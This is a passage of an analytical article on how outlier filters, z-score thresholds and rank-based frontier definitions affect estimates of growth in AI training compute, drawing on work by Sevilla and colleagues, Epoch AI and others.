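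He has a point, and it also applies to the 2022 filter. A first attempt at Hanabi may use little compute because nobody has yet tried to scale it up, while an efficient image classifier uses little because its developers worked to reduce it. Both can have the same z-score. If efficient models become more common, the average compute of notable models grows more slowly, and a filter that removes them hides the slowdown. An analyst who wants to know how compute is growing across notable work should keep them in. Removing them is easier to justify when the question is how fast developers scale up projects that depend on scale, but the analyst should then say so and preferably check why each model used little compute.

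### Alternatives from statistics

Statisticians have long had better tools for small samples with a few strange values. The simplest change is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD). To get the MAD, take each value's distance from the median, ignore the sign, and find the median of those distances. The modified z-score is then

M = 0.6745 × (y − median) / MAD

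The constant puts M on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, Iglewicz and Hoaglin proposed treating points with M beyond 3.5 as outliers. A single extreme value barely moves a median, so including the candidate in its own window matters much less. The table shows the results of each method for the six models from the worked example.

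| Candidate's log compute | z-score, candidate left out | z-score, candidate counted | Modified z-score, candidate counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | −2.8 (removed) | −1.7 (kept) | −2.7 (kept) |
| 17 | −4.2 (removed) | −1.97 (kept) | −4.0 (removed) |
| 15 | −7.1 (removed) | −2.1 (removed) | −6.7 (removed) |
| Two candidates, both at 15 | −2.1 (both removed) | −1.6 (both kept) | −4.3 (both removed) |

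The modified score easily detects the masked pair. But it doesn't help in windows with only one or two models, and the cutoff of 3.5 is still a chosen convention.

Formal outlier tests adjust the cut-off to the sample size. *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes a test for a single outlier in roughly bell-shaped data. It uses the ordinary z-score, with the suspected outlier included in the mean and standard deviation. At the usual 5% level, the cut-off for one low outlier is about −1.7 for five models, −1.9 for seven and −2.9 for forty. By this standard, a fixed cut-off of −2 is too strict to catch any outliers in the smallest windows, and it removes models too readily when a window contains many.

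Grubbs' test assumes that there is at most one outlier, which an analyst seldom knows in advance. NIST's *Extreme Studentized Deviate Test* describes a generalized test that requires only a maximum number of outliers. The analyst removes the most extreme value, recalculates, and repeats up to that maximum, then decides how many of the removals were justified. Both tests assume a normal distribution, which compute data from after 2015 may not follow because a cluster of very large models lies well above the rest.

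Researchers can also keep every model and fit the line differently. ISO's (2010) standard on outliers covers robust regression as well as outlier detection. Under least squares, a model 3 OOMs below the line counts nine times as much as a model 1 OOM below it. Minimising absolute distances instead of squared ones reduces this to three times. The Theil–Sen estimator, another robust method, takes the median of the slopes between every pair of models. If five low models were added to a sample of 98, only about a tenth of the pairs would include one of them, so the median slope would usually change little.

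For a compute trend, a robust method seems better than a filter, since no model drops out for being just past a threshold and nobody has to pick outliers by eye. But most robust methods treat high and low outliers alike, so they would also reduce the influence of the very large models that Sevilla and colleagues wanted to keep. The trend would then be closer to that of the typical notable model. An analyst who cares about the largest models can select them by rank instead, as Epoch AI did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* lists lower sensitivity to low-compute models as one advantage of this approach.

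## Separating large-scale models with a z-score threshold

Sevilla and colleagues put the models with unusually high compute in a separate group and fitted a line to that group, whereas a robust fit would have given those models less weight. This group is the basis for the last of the three eras in the paper's title, the "Large-Scale Era," which begins in late 2015 with DeepMind's AlphaGo.

### The split and its result

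The rule uses the same kind of z-score as the low-compute filter, but applies it to the high end of the compute range. From late 2015 on, a model counts as large-scale if its log compute is at least 0.76 standard deviations above the mean of models published around the same time. All other models that passed the low-compute filter count as regular-scale. Judging by the published fit, models from 2016 to 2022 scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.4 OOMs. To count as large-scale, a model therefore typically had to use at least 12 times as much compute as the trend line predicted for its date.

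The two groups have very different growth rates for 2016 to 2022:

| Group | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Multiple per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 79 | 6.7 months | 4.9 to 10.0 | 3.5x |
| Regular-scale | 60 | 5.9 months | 4.4 to 7.9 | 4.1x |
| Large-scale | 19 | 10.7 months | 7.9 to 25.6 | 2.2x |

Compute grows more than 1,000-fold over five years at the regular-scale rate and about 50-fold at the large-scale rate. Dropping the large-scale models doesn't change the doubling time for 2010 to 2022, so the split matters mostly for questions about recent years or the largest models.

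The intervals for the two groups meet at 7.9 months, so the two growth rates are only just distinguishable. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* says that the slower growth of the large-scale group might be noise, and that group's interval doesn't account for the effect of choosing those 19 models.

The group of large-scale models also changes within the paper. In the summary of main results it has 16 models and a doubling time of 9.9 months, while in the later test of different thresholds it has 20 models and a doubling time of 10.3 months. In the long-run comparison, dropping large-scale models removes 21 models from the sample that starts in 2010 but only 19 from the sample that starts in 2012, so two of them must date from 2010 or 2011, well before the large-scale era. These discrepancies are small next to the intervals, but anyone who quotes a large-scale growth rate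 from the paper should say which estimate they are using.

### Why the large-scale group can't stay slow

According to the fitted lines, large-scale models used over 1,000 times as much compute as regular-scale models at the start of 2016 and 30 times as much by early 2022. If both growth rates had continued, the lines would have met in about 2027.

That can't happen under a z-score rule. The rule picks models that used far more compute than their contemporaries, so the threshold rises as the field grows. A group chosen this way can grow more slowly than the field for a while if its first members were extreme. In the long run it has to grow about as fast as the field, unless the differences between models keep shrinking.

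Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) makes a similar argument, reusing the large-scale group with five newer models added by visual inspection. It finds that the dollar cost of training grew by 0.2 OOMs a year for this group and by about 0.5 for all systems. The report notes that this gap can't last long, because the field as a whole would overtake the large-scale systems. It attributes the gap mainly to early outliers, especially AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which make later large models look less extreme.

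The window is one-sided at the end of the dataset, which weakens the low-compute filter there and also makes it easier for recent models to count as large-scale. Given the scatter and growth of the 2016 to 2022 sample, a model from the middle of the period needs about 12 times the compute on the trend line to qualify, but a model from the final month needs only about four times. The large-scale group therefore includes relatively small recent models, which flatten its trend line. A rough calculation puts the effect at 0.04 OOMs a year, enough to lengthen the estimated doubling time from a true 9.7 months to 10.7. This explains only a small part of the difference between the groups.

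### How a changing mix speeds up a pooled fit

Pooling the two groups can give a growth rate that is too high for both. Suppose large and regular projects each grow by 0.6 OOMs (4x) a year, and the large ones are always 2 OOMs above the regular ones. All the projects are regular in the first year, and the share of large ones rises steadily to 40% over the next five years.

As in the earlier example of a field with large and small projects, the error is the gap between the groups multiplied by the yearly change in their shares. The pooled slope is

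0.6 + 2 × 0.40 / 5 = 0.76 OOMs per year

or 5.8x a year instead of 4x. (It's a coincidence that 0.76 is also the z-score threshold.) The doubling time falls from 6.0 months to 4.8, although no group of projects has sped up.

The effect ends when the mix stops changing. If the share of large projects stays at 40%, the pooled slope goes back to 0.6. An analyst who fitted the two periods separately would report very fast growth and then a slowdown, when the only change was that a new kind of project appeared and its share then levelled off.

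The real data show a shift of about this size before 2018. For September 2012 to December 2017, including seven large-scale models from the last 27 months of that period raises the slope from 0.80 to 0.98 OOMs a year.

After 2016, changes in the mix of regular-scale and large-scale models seem to have hardly affected the pooled growth estimate. If each group's share of models is constant, the pooled slope should be roughly the average of the two group slopes, weighted by the number of models. For 60 regular-scale and 19 large-scale models, this average is 0.55 OOMs a year, a doubling time of 6.6 months, compared with the published 6.7 months.

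### Biderman's objection and the threshold test

Stella Biderman, a machine learning researcher who posts as StellaAthena, found the large-scale label suspicious. In a comment on Sevilla and colleagues' LessWrong post, she wrote that they seemed to have relabelled "a handful of the most expensive models each year". She asked why they had left out Turing NLG, GPT-J, GShard and Switch Transformers, all large language or translation models, and whether it was only because none of them was the largest of its year.

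Her description is close to what the rule does. In a bell curve, 22% of the values are more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean. The sample has about 13 models a year after 2016, so the rule would label about three a year as large-scale even if every model came from a single population. That makes about 18 models over the six years, and the actual count was 19.

Sevilla agreed that suspicion was reasonable but defended the distinction. He thought companies had abruptly raised their training budgets for a few flagship models around 2016, and that a single trend fits that jump poorly. He described the selection as "half intuition and half convenience" and gave the cut-off as 0.72 rather than 0.76. He also named 13 models that could reasonably go on either side of it, including three of Biderman's four, which is a lot for a group of 19.

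He also conceded that the authors should have been more open about the effect of the threshold, and they added a test to the revised paper. The table shows the test's results for 83 models from 2016 to 2022. The last column shows how many models would be above each threshold if they all followed a single bell curve.

| Threshold | Large-scale models | Large-scale doubling time (95% interval) | Regular-scale doubling time | Large-scale models expected from one bell curve |
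|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 20 | 10.3 months (7.6 to 21.9) | 6.0 months | 19 |
| 0.60 | 26 | 10.7 months (7.8 to 19.5) | 6.0 months | 23 |
| 0.54 | 32 | 11.6 months (8.3 to 22.1) | 6.7 months | 24 |

The differences are small, as Sevilla and colleagues said. The test shows that the slow growth among large-scale models doesn't depend on setting the threshold at exactly 0.76, which matters because they chose that value to match a judgement made by eye.

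But the test doesn't resolve Biderman's doubt about whether the large-scale models are a separate category at all. If all the models formed one population with constant scatter around its trend, training compute for the models above any threshold would grow at the same rate as for the whole population, so the slope would also be stable across thresholds. The three large-scale groups also overlap, since the 20 models above 0.76 make up most of the 32 above 0.54, so similar slopes aren't surprising.

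The number of models near the border is more informative than the slopes. If the large-scale models stood clearly apart, moving the threshold slightly within the gap would reclassify very few models. Moving it from 0.76 to 0.54 reclassifies 12, about twice as many as you'd expect in that range from a bell curve. There could still be two overlapping populations, but then you couldn't reliably tell from a z-score which one a borderline model belongs to.

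Both groups grow more slowly at the lowest threshold, probably because most of the 12 borderline models are recent. They used less compute than the other late models in the large-scale group, so adding them lowers the end of that group's trend line. They were also among the largest late models in the regular-scale group, so removing them lowers the end of its line too. Eleven of the 13 models on Sevilla's list of doubtful cases date from 2019 or later, which fits this explanation.

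The test doesn't explain away the difference in growth between the two groups. A single population could produce that difference if its scatter shrank over time, but not if its scatter stayed constant. When a bell curve is split at a z-score of 0.76, the average of the upper part is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average of the rest. The two fitted lines are 3.1 OOMs apart at the start of 2016 and 1.5 OOMs apart in early 2022. One bell curve would give the same distances if its standard deviation fell from 1.8 OOMs to 0.9 over the period, which is consistent with the average scatter of about 1.4 OOMs. So the published fits could reflect either a separate class of flagship projects or a single field in which smaller projects were catching up.

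A more direct test would be to subtract the trend and check whether two bell curves fit what remains better than one, with a penalty for the extra parameters. Another option is to define the large-scale group by something other than compute, such as the developer's budget, and check whether that group's compute follows a different trend.

### Two readings of OpenAI's 3.4 months

The split also helped Sevilla and colleagues explain why OpenAI had found so much faster growth. They fitted one trend to their data up to DeepMind's AlphaZero in December 2017, roughly the period OpenAI had studied, and another to the data after it.

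| Period | All models | Regular-scale | Large-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 4.5 months | 3.0 months (from September 2015) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 4.2 months | 8.7 months |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 5.7 months | 10.7 months (from September 2015) |

If the models follow a single trend, compute doubled about every four months until the end of 2017 and about every five months after that. In that case, OpenAI's rate was right for its time, and the 2022 paper's rate is lower because it averages over both periods.

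If regular-scale and large-scale models follow separate trends, training compute for regular-scale models grew at about the same pace throughout, doubling every 4.5 months at first and every 4.2 months later. Large-scale models appeared in late 2015. On this reading, OpenAI's single trend line was steep because the mix of models changed, from regular-scale models at the start to large-scale models at the end.

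For all models, the table gives a doubling time of 3.7 months in the first part and 4.5 in the second, but 5.7 months for the whole period, which complicates both readings. Growth over the whole period can be slower than in both parts only if the level drops between them. Here, the first line ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the second starts twenty times lower, at 5 × 10^19. The cut comes just after a run of very large DeepMind systems, which raise the end of the first line.

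The "slowdown" in the one-trend reading is mostly a drop in the level of compute rather than slower growth. The intervals for the two doubling times, 2.8 to 6.2 months and 3.3 to 7.1 months, largely overlap. Removing the large-scale models shrinks the drop from a factor of 20 to a factor of 5. This somewhat supports the two-trend reading, but removing the largest models would shrink the drop even if they were not a separate class.

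One of the paper's two reasons for preferring two trends was that the single trend had failed to predict what happened after 2017. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would have grown more than 500-fold. This is good evidence against extending OpenAI's line, but not for a second trend, because the one-trend reading already includes a slowdown after 2017. A 10.7-month doubling time would also have predicted too large an increase between the two models, roughly sevenfold.

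Their other reason for a separate trend was that companies had become willing to spend far more than earlier trends would have suggested. They cited rough estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, and $4.6 million for GPT-3. This is the better of the two arguments, because a sudden change in budgets would explain a separate trend. But cost estimates of this kind usually start from the hardware or compute a project used, so they are weak independent evidence. The authors admitted that without inside knowledge they couldn't tell whether these projects continued a trend or were categorically different.

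"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" also treats it as encouraging that the regular-scale trend continues through 2016 without a break. The line for 2010 to 2015 ends at 3 × 10^18 FLOP, where the regular-scale line for 2016 to 2022 begins. However, the earlier line includes all models, while the later one excludes the largest. Removing the top 22% of a bell curve lowers its average by 0.39 standard deviations, which here means a factor of about three. With the largest models included, the later line starts at 10^19 FLOP, about three times higher. The continuity therefore depends on excluding the largest models only from the later period. A fair comparison would apply the same threshold before 2016.

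### How the two-trend reading has fared

Some of the same authors soon set the split aside when forecasting the compute of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* uses one growth rate fitted to all models after 2010. It projected 8 × 10^25 FLOP for 2025, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP that year. The projection was too low, and the slower large-scale trend would have underestimated compute even more.

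In 2024, Epoch AI checked whether growth of 4x or 5x a year from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) would have predicted the training compute of the largest later models. The table adds Grok 4 and the large-scale rate from 2022 to this check.

| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Predicted with 10.7-month doubling | Predicted with 4x a year | Predicted with 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
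| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |

The large-scale rate underestimates GPT-4's training compute by a factor of about 8 and Grok 4's by about 30. Uncertainty in the fit doesn't fully explain these errors. Even with a doubling time of 7.9 months, the fast end of the rate's interval, the prediction for Grok 4 would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly eight times too low.

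The slow growth between 2016 and 2022 may still have been real. Sevilla and colleagues suggested several temporary causes, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the difficulty of building large computing clusters, and growth could have picked up again afterwards. But the choice of starting point also seems to have mattered a lot. When Epoch AI applied the old z-score rule to newer data for 2010 to May 2024, the large-scale group grew by 3.7x a year, compared with 2.3x for the 2016 to 2022 group. The rate over the longer period was close to the 4.1x for all notable models, as one would expect for a group defined by a moving threshold.

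Epoch AI has since replaced the z-score rule with a simpler one based on rank. Under the new rule, it still found that growth among the largest models slowed around 2018, but only to about 4.2x a year. This supports the 2022 finding of a slowdown, but not its size, because 4.2x a year is much faster than a 10-month doubling time. More recently, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth for the largest language models at 5x a year since 2020, a doubling time of 5.2 months.

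The forecasts of training cost have the same problem. In its 2023 report, Epoch AI extended the large-scale trend to forecast that a large-scale system would cost $80 million at the start of 2030, and extended the trend for all systems to forecast that an average milestone system would cost $500 million. The large-scale forecast was lower, even though its trend line started higher, because the line rose by 0.2 OOMs a year, or 1.6x. Epoch AI now estimates that training costs are rising 3.5x a year, which is much closer to the 2023 rate for all systems.

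In their summary of the paper, Sevilla and colleagues called the three eras one of its "more speculative contributions". They thought the finding was "at least somewhat robust" to the choice of threshold, but said they would need more data to be sure. Later data give little support to a separate, slower trend for the largest models. The composition effect doesn't depend on that trend, and it remains a good reason to distrust a single line fitted across the years when the first very large models appeared.

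Epoch AI now calls any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP "large-scale", regardless of its date. GPT-3 exceeds that cut-off, but the fitted line for the 2022 paper's large-scale group starts far below it, at 4 × 10^21 FLOP. A growth rate for large-scale models under the fixed cut-off therefore isn't comparable with the one from 2022.

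## Defining the frontier by rank

In 2024, Epoch AI began defining a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. More models pass a fixed cut-off such as 10^23 FLOP every year, and a z-score threshold moves with the average of the models in the dataset. Ranking avoids both problems but has some of its own.

### How a model qualifies

This running top-N rule keeps a model if fewer than N of the models published before it used more compute. The table applies the rule to seven made-up models with N = 3. It also marks the record-setting models, which used more compute than every model before them.

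| Order of release | Log compute | Larger models before it | Top 3 at release | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 21.0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 19.0 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 20.5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 20.2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 19.8 | 4 | No | No |
| 7 | 22.0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

The third model is the smallest of the seven, but it qualifies because only two models came before it. The sixth doesn't qualify, even though it used about six times as much compute as the third. To qualify, a new model has to use more compute than the Nth-largest model so far, and that threshold never falls as more models are released.

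Under the rank rule, a model keeps its frontier status after larger ones overtake it. Its status can change only if the data up to its release date are corrected, for example when an older model is newly found or a compute estimate is revised. Under the old z-score rule, its status also depended on what other developers released over the following year and a half.

Near-copies of a model can take up several of the ten places in the ranking. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) leaves out fine-tuned versions (models trained further from another listed model) to avoid counting costs twice, which also stops one large model from filling two places.

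The order of ranking and filtering also matters. To compare Chinese developers with the rest of the world, Epoch AI took the running top ten in each group, then restricted the data to language and multimodal models released since 2018. If it had cut the data at 2018 first, the first ten models in each group would have qualified whatever their size.

### Records, quantiles and distance from a trend

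When N = 1, the frontier includes only record-setting models. Sevilla and colleagues fitted trends to these models in an appendix but cautioned against relying on the results, because outliers are likely to dominate the fits. They thought records reflect expensive efforts to advance the state of the art more than they reflect the general trend in compute.

When the sample includes only models that set a new compute record, an outlier affects the estimate both through its own value and by excluding other models. If compute at the top grows by 0.6 OOMs a year and one developer trains a model with ten times the compute of the trend, a model on the trend will take about 20 months to surpass it. The sample excludes all models released in between. Under the top-10 rule, the same outlier takes up only one of the ten places.

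Records are also rare. Sevilla and colleagues had only seven for 2009 to 2016. The estimated doubling time was 7.2 months, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 11.9 months, which corresponds to growth of about 2x to 15x a year.

A 2023 analysis by Lohn loosened the record rule slightly. According to Epoch AI, it kept models within 10% of the previous record holder's compute. This adds a few models that fall just short of the record, but a single outlier still raises the threshold for all later models, and Epoch AI considers the rule more sensitive to outliers than its own.

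A quantile rule keeps a fixed share of models, such as the top quarter of those published around the same time. The compute threshold then depends on how many small models the analyst has collected. With 40 models in a window, the top quarter is the ten largest. If the analyst finds 40 more small ones, the top quarter becomes the twenty largest, even though the ten largest models are the same.

Another option is to fit a line to all the models and keep those furthest above it. Cottier and colleagues compared this and two other methods with the top-10 rule. They selected models by compute but fitted the growth trend to training cost, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. Of 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, 41 were in the top ten at release. Their training cost grew 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 2.0x to 2.9x.

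Most selection methods gave similar results, but keeping the 20% of models furthest above the compute trend gave a flatter cost trend. Cottier and colleagues attribute this to an "artificially flat floor" that excludes many earlier models. The floor runs parallel to the trend for all models. An early model therefore has to be far above its contemporaries to be included, even if it was one of the largest of its day, which raises the early end of the sample.

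### Two definitions, one dataset

The z-score rule is a close relative of selection by distance from a trend, since it measures how far a model is above the local average. It also gives a flatter line. Epoch AI applied both definitions to its data for 2010 to May 2024:

| Definition | Multiple per year (90% interval) | OOMs per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 at release | 5.3x (4.9 to 5.7) | 0.72 | 5.0 months |
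| z-score above 0.76 | 3.7x (3.4 to 4.0) | 0.57 | 6.4 months |

The two rates differ by a factor of six over five years.

Epoch AI prefers the new definition because it is simpler, less sensitive to outliers and to models with low compute, and closer to what Epoch AI intuitively considers a frontier model.

An example shows how adding models affects each rule. Suppose a window holds 40 models with an average log compute of 22 and a standard deviation of 1, so the z-score cut-off is 22.76. Adding ten models at 19 lowers the cut-off to 22.54, so a model needs only 60% as much compute to qualify. Adding one model at 26 to the original 40 instead raises the cut-off to 22.98, so a model needs 1.7 times as much compute. Under the rank rule, the ten small models change nothing as long as the window already contains ten larger ones. The one large model raises the cut-off only from the tenth-largest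 of the original models to the ninth-largest.

The appeal to intuition is weaker, because the 0.76 threshold was also chosen by eye. Both definitions looked right to the people who wrote them, yet they give very different growth rates.

The largest training runs since 2020 also do not clearly favour either rate. If compute had grown from GPT-3 at the old definition's rate, Grok 4 would have used half as much as it did. At the new definition's rate, it would have used three times as much. This is a weak test because it uses only two models and both rates describe a longer period that starts in 2010.

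### How much N matters

The number ten is arbitrary, so Epoch AI repeated the fit with other values of N. The text gives the range as 1 to 20, but the published slopes start at 5. They include these:

| N | Multiple per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.32x | 4.85 to 5.76 |
| 10 | 5.27x | 4.83 to 5.67 |
| 11 | 5.15x (lowest) | 4.75 to 5.59 |
| 15 | 5.32x | 4.86 to 5.79 |
| 17 | 5.44x (highest) | 4.95 to 5.95 |
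| 20 | 5.43x | 5.00 to 5.89 |

The lowest and highest slopes differ by 0.024 OOMs a year, which compounds to about 30% over five years. Switching from the z-score rule to the top 10 changes the slope by more than six times as much. Cottier and colleagues also found similar growth in training costs for N = 3, 5 and 20, and called their estimate "moderately robust" to the choice of N.

Other decisions affected their cost trend more. When they dropped models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices they had to estimate, 22 of the 41 models remained and growth rose from 2.4x to about 3x a year. Both fits used the same rule for the frontier, but the second left out many of Google's models.

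Epoch AI tested the rank cutoff N again in a later analysis, which splits the growth of frontier compute since 2018 into faster chips, more chips, and longer training runs, and fits a separate line to each.

| Quantity | Multiple per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36 to 1.48 |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50 to 1.91 |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37 to 1.71 |
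| Training compute | 4.17x | 3.74 to 4.62 |

Multiplying the growth rates of the three parts gives 3.6x a year, less than the 4.17x for training compute. Epoch AI explains that different models are missing different figures, so each trend line is based on a slightly different sample. When it used only models with all three figures and multiplied the figures for each model, growth was 4.27x a year, which isn't significantly different from 4.17x.

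Epoch AI found no statistically significant differences in the growth of compute or of its components when it defined the frontier as the top 5, 10 or 15 models. The percentile ranges were so wide that only a large difference would have been significant. The largest change was in the share of growth that came from using more chips, which was 48% for the top 5 and 40% for the top 10. Starting the analysis in 2017, 2018 or 2019 also made little difference, except that chip speed grew by 1.6x a year from 2017 and 1.4x a year from 2018.

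These fits were bound to agree to some extent, because every model in the top 5 at release was also in the top 10 and the top 20. If the top 5 supplies half of the top 10 in every year, the slope for the top 10 is roughly the average of the slopes for ranks 1 to 5 and ranks 6 to 10. Then if ranks 6 to 10 grew 0.10 OOMs a year more slowly than ranks 1 to 5, the slope for the top 10 would be only 0.05 OOMs a year lower than for the top 5.

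Fitting the ranks separately would be a better test. Nobody has published such a fit, but Epoch AI's slopes for N = 5, 10 and 20 allow a rough reconstruction under the same assumption, that each group makes up half of the next. They imply growth of 5.3x a year for ranks 1 to 5, 5.2x for ranks 6 to 10, and 5.6x for ranks 11 to 20. These rates are still close, so the agreement doesn't seem to come only from the overlap between groups.

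The small effect of N matters because Epoch AI has changed its definition of a frontier model. In mid-2026, when its database held just over 3,500 models, the definition was the top 10 at release. By the time the database had passed 3,600 models, it was the top 5. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the database now marks 138 models as frontier, about a tenth of those with a compute figure. This sample is smaller than the one in the 2024 analysis and has higher average compute at any given date, but the 2024 tests suggest that a line fitted to it should have about the same slope.

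### A growing sample raises the bar

Cottier and colleagues prefer ranking mainly because it depends less on how researchers collected the data. Quantiles and trend lines change when someone adds models from below the frontier. They argue that a ranking is "merely influenced by whether the dataset contains those frontier models".

Adding small models to the dataset doesn't change the compute needed to rank in the top ten, as the example with 40 models showed. But if the new entries include models of every size, some of them will enter the top ten and raise that threshold.

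Suppose log compute follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and its average never changes. The dataset has 20 models from the first year and 100 from ten years later. For simplicity, the analyst ranks each model only against others from the same year.

| | First year (20 models) | Ten years later (100 models) | Rise | Added to the slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
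| Share of models in the top 10 | 50% | 10% | | |
| Cut-off, OOMs above the average | 0.0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| Average of the top 10, OOMs above the average | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The cut-off for the top ten rises by about 0.13 OOMs a year even though typical compute hasn't changed. A fitted line follows the average of the selected models, which rises by about 0.10 OOMs a year. If typical compute grew by 0.6 OOMs a year, or 4x, the top-10 fit would give 0.7 OOMs, or 5x.

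The actual rule is a running one, which compares each model with all earlier models and not just those from the same year. This weakens the effect somewhat. Say that average log compute rises by g OOMs a year and that n models come out each year. Models from u years ago then have an average that is g·u lower, so fewer of them are above today's bar. Adding up over all past years, the bar is k OOMs above the current average, where

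(n / g) × [φ(k) − k·Q(k)] = 10

Here φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k, and Q(k) is the share of the curve above k. With g = 0.6, k rises from 0.22 at 20 models a year to 1.17 at 100. The average qualifying model moves up by 0.7 OOMs relative to the field, which adds about 0.07 OOMs a year to the slope. The formula treats n as constant over the preceding years, but allowing for its growth hardly changes the result.

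A fivefold increase in ten years is realistic. The number of notable models with a compute estimate has grown by 18% a year, to 44 for 2023, which implies about five in 2010. By the formula, nearly nine in ten models would qualify for the top 10 when there are five a year, but fewer than a quarter would when there are 44. The frontier line therefore starts close to the average notable model and ends well above it, which adds about 0.08 OOMs a year to its slope between 2010 and 2023.

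The published growth rates for frontier and notable models, 5.3x and 4.1x a year, differ by about 0.11 OOMs a year. Most of that difference could come from growth in the number of models ranked, so it is not clear evidence that the largest developers are scaling up faster than the rest. This estimate is rough because it assumes a constant spread of 1 OOM and steady growth in the number of models.

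Changing N doesn't reveal the problem because, by the same formula, the growing sample adds between 0.07 and 0.08 OOMs a year whether N is 5, 10 or 20. All the fits in Epoch AI's test could be too steep by about the same amount and still give similar growth rates. The z-score rule avoids this effect because it selects a roughly constant share of the models, so the growing sample may also explain about half of the gap between 5.3x and 3.7x.

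The rule is least selective in the earliest years. To make the top ten in January 2010, a model only had to beat the tenth-largest of the 19 earlier models in the 2022 dataset, which was roughly the median of all models since 1952. Sevilla and colleagues had only seven models from 2010 and 2011, and most or all of them would have qualified. Epoch AI has since increased the number of models from before 2010 to 215, compared with 3,306 from later years, but still calls this early coverage "quite sparse". If it has missed any large early models, adding them would raise the threshold for 2010 and exclude some of the smaller models that now lower the start of the trend line.

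Whether the effect is an error depends on why the sample grew. If more developers are training large models, the tenth-largest is bigger than it would otherwise have been, and a forecaster of the largest runs should count that as growth. If researchers have become better at finding models and estimating their compute, the extra growth is an artefact. Both have happened since 2010. An analyst can't separate their effects using the number of models alone, but can estimate the total effect by drawing the same number of models at random from each year, ranking them, and refitting the line.

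The argument for ranking is strongest if researchers already knew of nearly all the largest models in every year, so that models added later were small. This is plausible for the mid-2010s, when developers usually published their methods, but less plausible for recent closed models, some of which have no compute estimate. When a large model is missing, the top ten may instead include a smaller one that would otherwise have ranked eleventh.

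## Keeping or excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Deliberately excluding a large model also changes the estimated frontier trend. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that frontier compute had recently grown 4.2x a year, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. The same kind of fit gave 3.3x a year with both included.

DeepMind built AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero to play Go. In the 2022 dataset, AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times the training compute of the largest earlier model. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used about twice as much as AlphaGo Master, and no model in the dataset exceeded it until August 2021.

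### Why the date of an outlier matters

Suppose an analyst has one model a year for eleven years. Ten of them lie exactly on a line with a slope of 0.6 OOMs a year, and one is 1.5 OOMs too high, or about 30 times. By the least-squares formula, the high model changes the slope by

1.5 × (years after the middle year) / 110

where 110 is the sum of the squared distances of the eleven dates from the middle one. A model from before the middle year counts as a negative number of years.

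| Position of the high model | Fitted slope (OOMs per year) | Multiple per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third year | 0.56 | 3.6x | 6.5 months |
| Sixth year (the middle) | 0.60 | 4.0x | 6.0 months |
| Eleventh year (the last) | 0.67 | 4.7x | 5.4 months |

The same training run can therefore make growth look faster at first and slower a few years later, when newer models have been added and the run is near the start of the series.

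AlphaGo Zero was the latest of the twelve systems with a compute figure in OpenAI's 2018 post, and it lies about 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above a line fitted to the other eleven. Removing it lowers the estimated growth rate from 1.10 to 0.99 OOMs a year, or from 13x to 10x, which is still fast.

In a series from 2016 to 2022, both AlphaGo systems come early, so they flatten the line. In longer series they fall near the middle and hardly affect the slope. For example, the models from 2010 onwards in the 2022 paper have an average publication date of roughly the end of 2017. Epoch AI's single line for frontier models from 2010 to May 2024 grows 5.26x a year with the two systems and 5.30x without them. Excluding them still improved the line's predictions, reducing the average squared error by more than a quarter when Epoch AI tested it on models held back from the fit.

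### Measuring growth from AlphaGo Zero

Alex Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that OpenAI's trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. By his count, the compute of the largest training runs doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once in the next three years. Staying on the trend would have required a model trained with around 100 times the compute of GPT-3.

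He starts his comparison from AlphaGo Zero, which he estimated used two thirds as much compute as GPT-3. The table shows how the growth rate up to GPT-3 changes with the starting point. It uses 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 and OpenAI's estimates for two large Google projects from 2016.

| Starting model | Date | Increase up to GPT-3 (May 2020) | Multiple per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
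| Google's translation system | September 2016 | 44x | 2.8x | 8 months |
| Neural Architecture Search | November 2016 | about 130x | 4.0x | 6 months |
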